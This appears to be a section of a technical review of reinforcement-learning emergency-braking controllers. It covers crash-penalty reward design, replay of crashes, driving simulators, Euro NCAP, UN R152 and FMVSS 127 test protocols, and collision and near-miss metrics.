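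The paper argues that if the crash penalty were the same at any speed, the agent would not slow down when a crash was unavoidable. That is a good reason to include the speed term, but with these weights the term barely outweighs the penalty for braking. A car that brakes fully from 60 to 18 km/h, just before crossing the 3 m line, loses about 2.2 points for braking and reduces its crash penalty by about 2.5. Below roughly 20 km/h, slowing further adds more to the braking penalty than it takes off the crash penalty, however close the pedestrian is.

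Chae and colleagues report that the agent braked fully in the test crashes, which they judged unavoidable because of the car's speed. The speed term in the reward is probably not the reason. If the agent estimates even a 5% chance of stopping in time, it gains about 5 points by braking, twice the most it can gain from the speed term. Discounting also favours braking, because delaying the crash by one step is worth 10 points with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1 point with 0.99. Both incentives lower the impact speed only as a side effect. A designer who wanted to reward softer crashes directly could raise $\eta$ to 1, which would make the crash penalty 378 points at 60 km/h and 125 at 18 km/h.

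### Remembering the crashes

A crash penalty works only if the agent keeps training on crashes. The replay memory drops its oldest experiences as new ones arrive, so crashes become rare in it as the agent improves. If the memory holds about 200 encounters, an agent that crashes once in 200 has about one crash stored, and nearly all its training batches contain none. The network's weights keep changing to fit ordinary driving, and its estimates for the last moments before an impact can drift until the car crashes again.

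Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, showed that this happens even on a simple problem with one continuous variable and two actions. Their deep Q-network kept returning to the catastrophe as long as it was learning. They point out that a larger penalty does not solve the problem, because it has no effect once the replay memory has dropped the experiences that contain it.

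To keep the agent learning from crashes, Chae and colleagues added a "trauma memory", a separate store for up to 1,000 crash steps. Each update combines 10 of these with the usual 32 ordinary experiences, so crashes make up nearly a quarter of the training examples however well the agent drives. Only about half of the first 2,000 episodes included a crossing pedestrian, so the store can hardly have overflowed by then, and the agent was still training on its earliest crashes. Old crashes do not go out of date, because the training target for a crash is the penalty alone. The steps leading up to a crash still have to come from the ordinary memory.

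Total reward per episode settled at a high level after about 2,000 episodes with the trauma memory, but kept fluctuating without it. Chae and colleagues do not report repeated runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the explanation fits what Lipton and colleagues found.

A larger memory is the simplest alternative. In *Artificial Intelligence Controls for Vehicle Emergency Maneuvering*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Castania (2020) gave a braking agent a memory that could hold a million steps. Training lasted 2,000 episodes of at most 35 s, with a decision every 0.07 s, so the memory could not overflow and kept all of the agent's roughly 340 crashes. But the agent drew its batches at random, so it trained on those crashes only occasionally.

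*Prioritized Experience Replay* favours experiences with large temporal-difference errors, so replaying a crash depends less on chance. A new crash starts with the highest priority and is replayed often until the agent has learned from it. But the method updates an experience's error only when it replays that experience. If the network later predicts the crash penalty less accurately, the memory still holds the old, small error. The memory also discards old crashes, as an ordinary replay memory does.

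Prioritised replay has given discouraging results in driving so far. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* (2020), an agent trained with prioritised replay still crashed often on a simulated roundabout, possibly because it sampled too few crashes. Putra and Supeno (2024), in *Pengembangan Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) pada Autonomous Driving*, found that their braking agent learned more slowly with prioritised replay than without it, and blamed settings they had not yet tuned.

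Another approach is to cause crashes on purpose. Forced acceleration in the Salento agent's first episodes did this, but it did not preserve the crashes for later training. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), the researchers saved the starting conditions of every episode that ended badly and sometimes began later episodes from them throughout training. Unlike a stored crash, a restarted episode lets the agent try something else in the same situation. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve.

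Too many crashes during training can also be a problem, because they can make the agent too conservative. *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025) reports this at road junctions, where nearly random early driving causes many collisions. Its method stores crashes and safe runs separately and draws half of each batch from each store. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Harmonic Gradient for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides experiences more finely, into collisions, braking, leaving the permitted area and normal driving.

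Choosing the proportions of training examples by hand can distort what the agent learns. For example, if one in 100 encounters with a person at the kerb 30 m ahead ends in a crash with a 100-point penalty, the correct expected penalty is 1 point. But if half of the training examples come from runs that ended in a crash, the estimate drifts towards 50 points, and the agent will brake for almost everyone. The Hanyang method largely avoids this because it stores only the final step, when the pedestrian is already in the road and the outcome is certain. Prioritised replay corrects for the distortion by giving smaller updates to experiences it samples too often.

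Lipton and colleagues changed the reward as well as the memory. They trained a second network on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples to estimate the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps, and subtracted a multiple of that probability from the target. This penalizes the agent for approaching danger, before any crash. On the Atari game *Asteroids*, the agent scored more and had fewer catastrophes than an ordinary deep Q-network. The method helped only when the warning came early enough for the agent to react. At 50 km/h, the Hanyang agent would need a warning at least nine steps, or 0.9 s, ahead.

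### Paying only for how the episode ends

Castania's agent is rewarded only at the end of each episode. It earns 100 points for stopping when the pedestrian crosses and 100 for driving past a pedestrian who stays put, or 50 if it passes at least 10 km/h below its target speed. It loses 100 points if it hits anything, whatever the speed, and 100 if the episode lasts longer than 35 s. The time limit is meant to discourage needless stops, because a car that stops for a standing pedestrian waits until the time runs out.

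The design is easy to understand and leaves the agent free to find its own way of braking. However, a needless stop and a collision with a pedestrian both carry a penalty of 100 points. An agent that had to commit immediately to stopping or driving on should therefore stop only if it thought the pedestrian more likely than not to cross, an odd consequence that Castania does not mention. A rough calculation for 50 km/h suggests that discounting lowers this threshold to roughly 30%, because the time-out penalty arrives so late that it shrinks to a few points. Even 30% is more than ten times the threshold implied by the Hanyang weights.

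The trained agent behaved as expected from this reward. In 1,000 test episodes it never stopped needlessly for a standing pedestrian, but it hit about 30% of the pedestrians who crossed. The reward was not the only cause of the collisions. Castania attributes them to too little training, and very short warning times also contributed.

This design does not reward gentle braking or a slower impact. The simulator could report how severe each collision was, but Castania chose not to use the figure. The agent can brake hard, release the brakes and brake again without penalty, or slow by just under 10 km/h as a precaution, also without penalty.

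### Paying for the approach

*Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (Dubey, Agrawal and Kasad, 2020) takes its crash penalty from the Hanyang study and adds a small constant reward for every step without trouble. Its agent, which can choose any amount of brake or throttle, also receives a penalty for stopping too far from an obstacle, which grows with the square of the distance. These changes are meant to make the agent drive more like a human. But an episode ends when the car crashes or stops too early, so when the obstacle is stationary, the agent can collect more of the per-step reward by creeping towards it than by approaching at a normal speed. Looking for such loopholes is another of the checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*.

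### Making severity count

The Lund reward makes impact speed central. The ego vehicle is the middle one of three, and the lead vehicle brakes as hard as it can. Wang and colleagues at Lund subtract a penalty proportional to the square of the closing speed for each collision, whether with the vehicle ahead or the one behind:

$$r_{\text{collision}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} k_i\, \tilde{v}_i^{\,2}\, \mathbf{1}[\text{collision } i]$$

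Here $\tilde{v}_i$ is the closing speed in collision $i$ and $k_i$ is a weight. Reducing the closing speed from 60 to 18 km/h cuts this penalty by 91%, compared with 2.5% in the Hanyang formula. This gives the agent a strong incentive to keep braking even when it cannot prevent a crash. With equal weights, it should also choose two collisions at 3 m/s over one at 6 m/s, because $9 + 9$ is less than 36. Counting collisions would make that choice look worse, even though it does less damage.

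The reward has three other parts. One penalises sudden changes in the braking command. Another is a bonus for finishing without a collision. The agent loses this bonus in even the lightest crash, so it acts like the fixed 100 points in the Hanyang penalty. The last penalises risk before a collision, and grows as the gap or the time-to-collision shrinks. As printed, the formula also gives a large penalty when the gap is widening, because the time-to-collision is then negative. The training code presumably handles that case separately.

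The paper does not give the weights, which the researchers planned to publish with their code, so the balance between a smooth ride, a small risk and a light collision cannot be worked out as it can for the Hanyang reward. That balance would have to be different for pedestrians. Two lorries can touch at walking pace without much harm, but a person hit at 18 km/h may be badly hurt, so a large fixed penalty makes more sense in that case.

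Agents trained on the same reward can learn to brake differently. Wang and colleagues trained two continuous-action methods, PPO and SAC, on the same reward and tested them from the same starting positions. In one scenario, with 5 m to the vehicle ahead and 9 m to the one behind, the PPO agent first accelerated and then braked as hard as it could, which kept it further from the vehicle behind. The SAC agent braked through most of the run and stayed further from the vehicle ahead.

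### Changing the weights with the scene

All these rewards keep their weights fixed, so the price of caution is the same on an empty road as at a busy crossing. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, let the weights depend on what the camera shows:

$$R = w_{\text{safe}}\, g_{\text{safe}} + w_{\text{eff}}\, g_{\text{eff}} + g_{\text{smooth}}$$

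The efficiency term $g_{\text{eff}}$ rewards the agent for speed, and $g_{\text{smooth}}$ penalises large changes in speed. The safety term $g_{\text{safe}}$ includes a fixed penalty for a collision and a running penalty proportional to $v^2/d$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $d$ its distance from the pedestrian. Half this ratio, $v^2/(2d)$, is the constant deceleration the car would need to stop within $d$. At 50 km/h and 10 m it is 9.6 m/s², which is about the limit of the brakes. The running penalty therefore grows as stopping becomes harder, which gives the agent a reason to slow down early. The Hanyang agent, by contrast, incurs an extra penalty for slowing down early.

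Six written rules set the safety weight and the efficiency weight. Software labels the objects in the camera image and estimates its confidence in each label. One safety rule applies when a pedestrian is on the road straight ahead, another when somebody is on a crossing, and a third when a vehicle hides part of a crossing. The efficiency rules apply when the lane is empty and there is no crossing, or when the car approaches or reaches a clear crossing. The safety weight is the average confidence in the three safety rules, adjusted for their importance, and the efficiency weight is calculated in the same way. The rules are used only during training.

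Asodia and colleagues trained a PPO agent with this reward in the CARLA driving simulator, where a parked vehicle partly or completely hid a pedestrian crossing. They then removed the subtler rules, leaving only the rule about a pedestrian straight ahead, the rule about an empty lane, or both. They tested each version for 100 episodes in each of six settings, which combined three traffic densities with two levels of visibility. The table gives the range over those settings.

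| Rules used in training | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 1–5% | 0% |
| Only one safety rule, all efficiency rules | 89–98% | 0% |
| All safety rules, only one efficiency rule | 2–8% | 0–27% |
| One safety rule and one efficiency rule | 6–21% | 0–1% |

The agent with only one safety rule crashed almost every time, but an agent without the subtler safety and efficiency rules did fairly well. The balance between the safety and efficiency weights seems to matter more than any single rule. Cutting only the safety rules left the reward for speed high near crossings but shrank the penalty for danger, so the agent learned to drive through. Cutting only the efficiency rules made it hesitate, sometimes until time ran out.

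This design should encourage caution near a hidden crossing and faster driving elsewhere, as long as the image software recognises the scene correctly. In one run through heavy traffic, the confidence in the rule for a clear crossing rose and fell sharply as pedestrians walked on and off, and the reward weights changed with it. The car also briefly started to move while people were still crossing.

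## Which simulators and scenarios are used, and how do they compare with official tests?

A simulator for braking research has to compute how the car moves, what the agent perceives and how other road users behave. The table compares five options, from simplest to most elaborate.

| Simulator | What it computes | What it leaves out | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic model | Position and speed from a commanded deceleration | Tyres, suspension, sensors | The researcher's choice |
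| SUMO, open-source traffic software | Speeds and positions of whole streams of vehicles, each following a rule for keeping its distance | Tyres, suspension, camera and radar signals | 1 s by default, adjustable |
| MATLAB/Simulink, general engineering software | Whatever equations the engineer assembles, with ready-made blocks for vehicles and sensors | Anything the engineer does not add | The engineer's choice, fixed or varying |
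| PreScan, commercial software for driver-assistance systems | Roads, vehicle dynamics, radar and camera detections | Behaviour that nobody has scripted | 0.1 s between decisions in the Hanyang study |
| CARLA, an open-source driving simulator | Camera images, vehicle dynamics, towns, weather, traffic | The brake hydraulics and measured tyres of a particular car | 0.07 s between decisions in the Turin thesis |

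A kinematic model needs only two equations for each step of length $\Delta t$:

$$v_{n+1} = \max(0,\ v_n - a_n \Delta t), \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_n + v_{n+1})\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $x$ its position and $a$ its deceleration. The stopping distance is correct if a real car would achieve $a$, and a third equation can account for the brakes' delay. The Lund reward depends only on gaps, closing speeds and braking commands, all of which such a model supplies.

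SUMO is better suited to studying traffic flow than emergency stops. By default, it updates each car's speed once a second and moves the car at the new speed for that whole second. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 50 km/h therefore drops to 5.9 m/s after one step and stops after two, covering 5.9 m instead of the correct 12.1 m. With steps of 0.1 s, the error shrinks to about 0.7 m. By default, SUMO also overrides any command that would bring a car dangerously close to the one ahead. An agent trained with this check on will hardly ever crash, so it cannot learn the penalty for crashing.

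MathWorks built its emergency-braking example in Simulink. Its sensor blocks output lists of detected objects, with errors, without rendering images. PreScan can also model sensors, but Chae and colleagues bypassed them by giving their agent the pedestrian's position.

CARLA runs on a game engine. Castania describes its physics software as treating the car as a rigid body resting on sprung masses, one for each wheel with its suspension and tyre. A server simulates the world and draws the camera images, while a separate program sends the steering, throttle and brake commands. Researchers can make the server wait for each command. If they don't, the simulated car keeps moving while the network computes, as a real car would, but the runs are harder to repeat.

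Castania trained an agent in CARLA. The agent's only input was four successive camera frames, shrunk and converted to black and white, so it had to recognise the pedestrian as well as decide when to brake. Asodia and colleagues, and Khlifi and colleagues, also trained their agents in CARLA.

Realistic pedestrians take effort to model in any simulator. The Hanyang pedestrians, for example, either stay on the pavement or cross the road, and they never hesitate, turn back or react to the approaching car.

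### The usual encounters

The standard scenario in DQN braking research is a pedestrian who steps out at a set TTC. In the Hanyang study, the pedestrian stands five seconds' travel ahead of the car and starts to cross at a TTC chosen at random between 1.5 and 4 s for each episode. At 50 km/h with a TTC of 2 s, the pedestrian is 69 m away at the start and steps out when the car is 28 m away. Some of these encounters are hardly dangerous. A pedestrian who starts crossing at a TTC of 4 s and runs at 4 m/s, the top speed in the study, covers 16 m before the car arrives, which is enough to clear a typical two-lane road.

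Scenarios in which the pedestrian stays in place are nearly as common. The Hanyang and Turin agents both trained on them, because an agent trained only on crossing pedestrians would learn to stop for every pedestrian.

Few DQN studies include a child emerging from behind parked cars, a harder version of the scenario in which a pedestrian steps into the road. Castania included it by copying a Euro NCAP test, and Asodia and colleagues hid a whole crossing behind a parked vehicle. The main difficulty is perceiving the pedestrian. If the simulator gives the agent the pedestrian's coordinates, the researcher has to withhold them until the child would come into view, or the parked cars make no difference.

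The other main group of scenarios involves a lead vehicle that is stationary, slower than the ego vehicle, or braking. The Salento agent learned to keep a safe distance in such traffic. The Lund study adds a third vehicle behind the ego vehicle, so braking as hard as possible may avoid a collision in front but cause one behind. Few published studies use this three-vehicle setup.

Cut-ins, in which a vehicle from the next lane moves into the gap ahead, are also rare. They would be a useful test for a DQN because the most important object changes from one reading to the next. If the lead vehicle is 40 m ahead and 0.1 s later the newcomer is 10 m ahead, an agent that reads past positions, as the Hanyang agent does, receives data that look like one object approaching at 300 m/s. The designers would have to clear the history or train the agent on such jumps. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves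 the lane and reveals something beyond it. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2026), a test protocol for driver-assistance systems, includes a cut-out in which a large vehicle blocks the view.

### Drawing scenarios at random or hunting for crashes

Each scenario has many versions, and most researchers draw them at random. For training, Chae and colleagues drew the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the TTC from uniform distributions. For testing, they ran 10,000 episodes at each of 16 fixed TTCs from 0.9 to 3.9 s, the three shortest of which were outside the training range. Euro NCAP also selects cases at random. Carmakers predict their cars' results across a grid of speeds and impact points, and Euro NCAP randomly picks the few cases that a laboratory checks on the track.

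Random sampling estimates how often a controller crashes under the distribution of scenarios the researcher chose, but it is inefficient at finding rare failures. If a dangerous combination of speed, timing and position occurs once in 100,000 encounters, 10,000 random episodes have only about a 10% chance of including it.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to search for crashes directly. The test car approached a crosswalk under fixed rules, while a learning program controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The program received the highest reward for causing a collision through plausible movements. Without the plausibility condition, it could have caused a crash by making a pedestrian leap in front of the bumper, which would reveal nothing about the braking system.

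A search picks out crashes on purpose, so its results don't show how often crashes would happen in ordinary traffic. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated surrounding vehicles to make hostile manoeuvres at critical moments, leaving uneventful driving out of the training data. They knew how much more often each manoeuvre occurred than in ordinary traffic, so they could weight the results to estimate the crash rate without bias. They tested a real automated vehicle on tracks with simulated traffic around it, and the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than it would have in ordinary traffic.

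DQN braking studies mostly use random or fixed scenarios. These are adequate for comparing two agents, but an agent that passes has been tested only in situations its designers thought of.

### Speeds in the official tests

Official tests include many of the same encounters, with real cars and dummies on a track. Euro NCAP, a voluntary European programme, rates new cars for buyers. UN Regulation 152 sets conditions for approving cars and vans for sale in the countries that apply it. FMVSS 127 is a US federal standard that carmakers do not yet have to meet. The table gives the test car's speeds from the July version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) and from FMVSS 127, listed in the US government's online eCFR as *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

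| Scenario | Euro NCAP 2026 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking out from the near side at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–60 km/h, day and night |
| Adult running from the far side at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–60 km/h, day |
| Child emerging from behind parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, day and night | 10–50 km/h, day |
| Adult walking along the road ahead at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h, or up to 80 km/h with a warning to the driver, day and night | 10–65 km/h, day and night |
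| Adult standing in the car's path | None | 10–55 km/h, day and night |
| Stationary car ahead | 10–50 km/h, and 60–80 km/h with automatic braking or a warning | 10–80 km/h, and 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| Slower car ahead | 30–130 km/h, with the lead car at 20–70 km/h | 40–80 km/h, and 70–100 km/h if the driver also brakes, with the lead car at 20 km/h |
| Braking car ahead | 30–130 km/h, 1.0 s behind a car that brakes at 4 m/s² | 50 or 80 km/h, 12–40 m behind a car that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g |

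### Euro NCAP: graded results and random checks

Euro NCAP varies the point of impact as well as the speed. For example, the near-side adult pedestrian can be hit at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the car's width. The result depends on the car's speed at impact. In the protocol's example of a car approaching a stationary motorcycle at 60 km/h, only complete avoidance is rated green. Impacts at up to 10 km/h are yellow, up to 20 km/h orange, up to 30 km/h brown, and anything faster is red. Unlike a plain collision rate, this scoring gives some credit for a slower impact.

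The carmaker predicts a colour for every case. It may base the predictions on simulation or in-house tests, or claim them without evidence. For each scenario, the laboratory then runs three to five randomly chosen cases from the standard range and two from an extended range with less typical speeds or impact points. If a result is worse than predicted, the carmaker can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

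The laboratory runs the standard cases with a randomly chosen complication, such as a different driver input before the crash. Euro NCAP calls this a robustness layer. If the car does worse than predicted, the laboratory repeats the case without the complication. Michiel van Ratingen, the programme's head, told CarExpert in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, "We need to step away from those single point optimisations." The same concern applies to a learned controller, which may do well at the speeds it was trained on and badly at speeds between them.

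Some tests are too dangerous for the track, including all head-on collisions and those in which the lead car brakes from more than 100 km/h. For these, Euro NCAP accepts simulation or the manufacturer's own track data as evidence. Simulated braking therefore counts towards an official rating, but it must follow formal rules for virtual testing and may be checked physically. No DQN study described here has had its simulator checked in this way.

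The scenarios that DQN researchers usually copy make up a small part of the Euro NCAP rating. Frontal collisions account for 60 of the 100 crash-avoidance points, according to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*. Of those 60 points, 5 are for pedestrians crossing a straight road and 6.5 are for rear-end collisions with cars. Most of the rest are for cyclists, motorcyclists, turning and crossing traffic, and head-on collisions.

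### UN Regulation 152: a minimum for approval

UN Regulation 152 is less demanding. It covers car-to-car braking at 10 to 60 km/h and braking for pedestrians at 20 to 60 km/h. A car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h. Above that, it may hit the vehicle at a reduced speed.

The regulation has changed several times since the first version. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists tougher pedestrian requirements from 2020 on its page *UN R152*, with a phase-in from May 2024. It lists the next series of amendments, which added a car-to-bicycle test, as adopted at a UN session in March 2021. A further supplement was due for a vote in June 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 6 to the 02 series of amendments*, it would require two deliberate actions to switch off emergency braking together with stability control, and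 add special provisions for vehicles with automated driving systems.

UN negotiators were still discussing the wording of the basic requirements in 2026. One proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, would require a warning at least 0.8 s before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if there is too little time. It would also clarify that emergency braking means demanding a deceleration of at least 5.0 m/s². By that definition, the Hanyang agent's two stronger braking levels count as emergency braking, but its lightest, 2.9 m/s², does not. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) lists further meetings of the working group in September and November.

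Countries outside Europe also use the regulation. Under a rule in the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), Australia accepts approval to the regulation's car-to-car requirements as equivalent to its own. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's newer *Australian Design Rule 98/02* adds braking for pedestrians and bicycles, and applies to new models from November 2027 and to all vehicles from November 2028.

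### FMVSS 127: no contact allowed

In every FMVSS 127 test, the car must warn the driver and then stop, or slow to the target's speed, without touching the target. A collision counts as a failure even if braking made it less severe. The laboratory may choose any speed within the listed ranges, so a car that passes at 40 and 50 km/h could still fail at 47. Outside the tests, the system must also work at up to 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and up to 73 km/h for pedestrians.

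In the ordinary crossing test, the dummy starts 4 m to the side of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h (1.4 m/s). At that speed it would reach the middle of the path in about 2.9 s, but it may need up to 1.5 m to get up to speed, which adds up to 1.1 s. A car that did not brake would therefore hit the dummy 3 to 4 s after it started moving, which is at the easy end of the Hanyang range of 1.5 to 4 s. However, the dummy walks more slowly than any pedestrian in the Hanyang training.

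The hidden-child scenario leaves much less time to brake. Two parked cars stand at least 2.2 m to the side of the car's path, and the child walks out 1 m beyond the second one. At that minimum distance, with the test car at 50 km/h, the child comes into view about 2.3 m from the middle of the path, 1.7 s before the impact. An ideal car with a brake lag of 0.3 s can stop within the distance it covers in 1.2 s at that speed. The median production car needs the distance covered in 1.9 s, by the estimate from Taylor's track tests, and would probably touch the dummy.

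The FMVSS test with a braking lead vehicle can be harsher than Euro NCAP's. At 80 km/h, the FMVSS laboratory may place the test car 12 m behind the lead vehicle, a headway of 0.54 s, and brake the lead vehicle at 0.5 g. If that braking is immediate and the test car can slow at 8 m/s², it must reach full braking within about 1.4 s to avoid a collision. In the Euro NCAP test at the same speed, the headway is 1.0 s and the lead vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², so the test car has about 2.4 s. Neither test puts a vehicle behind the test car, so a system gains nothing by braking gently to protect a follower, as the middle vehicle in the Lund chain may have to.

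In tests above 80 km/h, a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. This imitates a driver who reacts but brakes too weakly, so the system has to supply the remaining braking. DQN agents usually train without a driver, so they don't learn to add to a driver's braking.

### Testing for false braking

FMVSS 127 also has two tests in which the car should not brake by itself. In the first, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate, 2.4 by 3.7 m and 25 mm thick, like those used to cover road works. In the second, it drives at 80 km/h between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The laboratory runs each test with and without the driver braking. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

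The limit is below the lightest braking the Hanyang agent can choose, 2.9 m/s² (0.30 g). If the brakes delivered that in full, one precautionary use of them would fail the test. Chae and colleagues count an episode with a standing pedestrian as a success if the car passes without an unnecessary stop, so the car could brake a good deal on the way and still succeed.

The two tests also differ from what DQN researchers typically mean by false braking, which is braking for a person who stays at the kerb. FMVSS 127 has no such test. Its stationary pedestrian dummy stands in the car's path with its back turned, and the car has to stop. An agent could therefore brake for everybody on the pavement and still pass both false-braking tests. A perfect record with standing pedestrians in a simulator is also no evidence that the agent won't brake for steel plates.

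### When the US standard takes effect

The published standard still requires compliance from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed delaying both dates by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The change was not final in early December, because the public has 60 days after the proposal's publication to comment. The proposal would also clarify how far the test speed may deviate and how to check that a car detects its own faults.

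The standard has been in dispute since NHTSA issued it in May 2024. That November, NHTSA responded to the industry's objections by correcting an error in the hidden-pedestrian test, but it kept the main requirements (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the carmakers' association went to court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule.

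### What a simulated copy leaves out

Chae et al. and Castania both copied Euro NCAP pedestrian tests into their simulators. Chae et al. used the 2016 protocol, with speeds from 20 to 60 km/h and the pedestrian coming from either side, and their agent passed every run. Castania chose three tests from the 2019 version: an adult running from the far side, an adult walking from the near side and a hidden child. These copies keep the speeds and timing but omit four parts of the physical test.

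The most important difference is the real sensor. In an official test, a camera or radar first has to find a dummy, sometimes with only the car's headlamps for light. FMVSS 127 limits ambient light in its night tests to 0.2 lux, about the light of a full moon. The Hanyang agent received the pedestrian's position, so darkness would not have affected it. The steel plate can also mislead sensors, because its metal can return a strong radar echo. A simulation doesn't reproduce this problem unless somebody models the echo.

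A simulated copy of an official test also lacks the real dummy. Euro NCAP uses adult and child targets that have moving legs and meet an international standard, and it measures the impact from a virtual box around each one. These targets are only stand-ins for people, but they are the same for every car. Castania compared them with CARLA's pedestrian figures. An agent trained on CARLA's rendered pedestrians may not recognise a dummy on a test track or a person in a street.

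Road friction limits how quickly a car can stop. Euro NCAP requires a dry track with a peak friction coefficient of at least 0.9, and FMVSS 127 specifies 1.02. From 50 km/h, the ideal braking distance is 10.9 m at 0.9 and 9.6 m at 1.02. The Hanyang agent's strongest braking level, 9.8 m/s², corresponds to a coefficient of 1.0 for the whole stop. The official procedures also control the tyres, the brakes and the load, but neither programme tests in rain or on ice.

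The simulated tests also omit repeated physical runs. A simulator with fixed starting conditions and no noise gives the same result every time, but results on a track vary. Euro NCAP allows a tolerance of 2 km/h on impact speeds because results vary between laboratories, in-house tests and simulations. Chae and colleagues report one score for each of the 18 combinations of nine speeds and two directions, with no measure of how much repeated runs would differ.

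## What do collision rates and safe-distance figures measure?

Euro NCAP grades a car by its speed at impact, and under FMVSS 127 a car fails if it makes any contact. Researchers who test learned controllers in simulation usually report a collision rate, the time the car spent too close to the vehicle ahead, or both. The table shows how to calculate these and the other common measures, where $d$ is the gap to the vehicle or person ahead and $\Delta v$ is the closing speed.

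| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Collision rate | Episodes that end in a crash, divided by all test episodes |
| Minimum TTC | Smallest value of $d/\Delta v$ in the episode, counting only moments when the gap is closing |
| Time below a safe distance | Total time for which $d$ is smaller than a chosen safe distance |
| Deceleration needed to avoid a crash | Largest value of $\Delta v^2/(2d)$ in the episode, again while the gap is closing |
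| Impact speed, or harm | Closing speed at contact, or an estimate of injury calculated from it |
| False-braking rate | Harmless episodes in which the car brakes, divided by all harmless episodes |
| Jerk | Change in deceleration from one time step to the next, divided by the length of the step |

### Crashes and their severity

A collision rate depends on what the researcher counts as a collision. Under the 3 m rule that Chae and colleagues use, a car that stops 2 m short of a crossing pedestrian counts as a collision, so their rate can't be lower than one that counts only physical contact.

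The collision rate also counts a light bump and a fatal impact equally. In the Lund study, Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 emergencies with a learned controller that they had stopped training early, and with a formula that picks one constant deceleration for the middle vehicle. The learned controller crashed in 74.7% of episodes and the formula in 85.3%. But average harm per episode, which grows with the square of the closing speed, was 12.2 for the learned controller and 9.9 for the formula. Dividing harm by the collision rate gives 16.4 per crash for the learned controller and 11.6 for the formula, so the learned controller's crashes were about 40% more severe on average.

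For pedestrians, a statistical model can turn impact speed into a risk of death. Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, use one that comes from German accidents involving 2,127 pedestrians:

$$P(\text{death}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,6.9 - 0.09v}}$$

Here $v$ is the impact speed in km/h. The risk of death is 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8.3% at 50 and 18% at 60. A controller that slows the car from 60 to 50 km/h before impact more than halves this risk, but its collision rate does not change. The formula leaves out injuries that people survive. At 18 km/h it gives a risk of 0.5%, although the pedestrian may be badly hurt.

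Porav and Newman trained one controller with a fixed penalty for each person involved in a crash and another with penalties from injury formulas like this one. They scored both with the injury formulas, and the second did better. That was likely, since it was trained on the same formulas, but the result shows that the choice of measure affects which controller comes out ahead.

### Near misses

An agent that never crashes in testing may still have come close many times. The usual measure of how close is time-to-collision (TTC), which *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces to work by Hayward in 1972. But TTC is undefined unless the gap is closing, so it shows no danger when two cars travel 2 m apart, both at 100 km/h. The deceleration needed to avoid a crash is zero in this case, so it shows no danger either.

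Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, analysed 745,540 video frames of one vehicle following another on an expressway in Nanjing. In 51.2% of them, the follower was no faster than the leader, so time-to-collision (TTC) was undefined. Laughter then calculated what would happen in each frame if the leader braked at 6 m/s² and the follower reacted after one second and braked equally hard. Of the frames classed as safe using a TTC threshold of 1.25 s, 14.4% would have ended in a collision. This share ranged from 0.3% to 66.4% across 27 combinations of assumed reaction time and braking strength.

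TTC also has to be read against the car's speed, as the speed-dependent braking thresholds do. A related measure, time-to-brake, has the speed built in. It is the time left before braking must start:

$$\text{TTB} = \text{TTC} - \frac{\Delta v}{2a}$$

Here $a$ is the strongest deceleration available, and the formula assumes that the object ahead keeps a constant speed. With a stationary obstacle 1.5 s away and braking at 8 m/s², a car travelling at 30 km/h has about 1 s left before it must brake, while one travelling at 100 km/h should have started braking 0.2 s ago.

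The deceleration a car needs to avoid a crash depends on its speed but not on how well its tires grip the road. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, describes the *brake threat number*, which divides the deceleration a car needs by the most it can achieve. At 1 or above, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. A car that needs 3 m/s² has a brake threat number of about 0.4 on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 m/s², and 1.5 on a slippery one, where it can brake at only 2 m/s².

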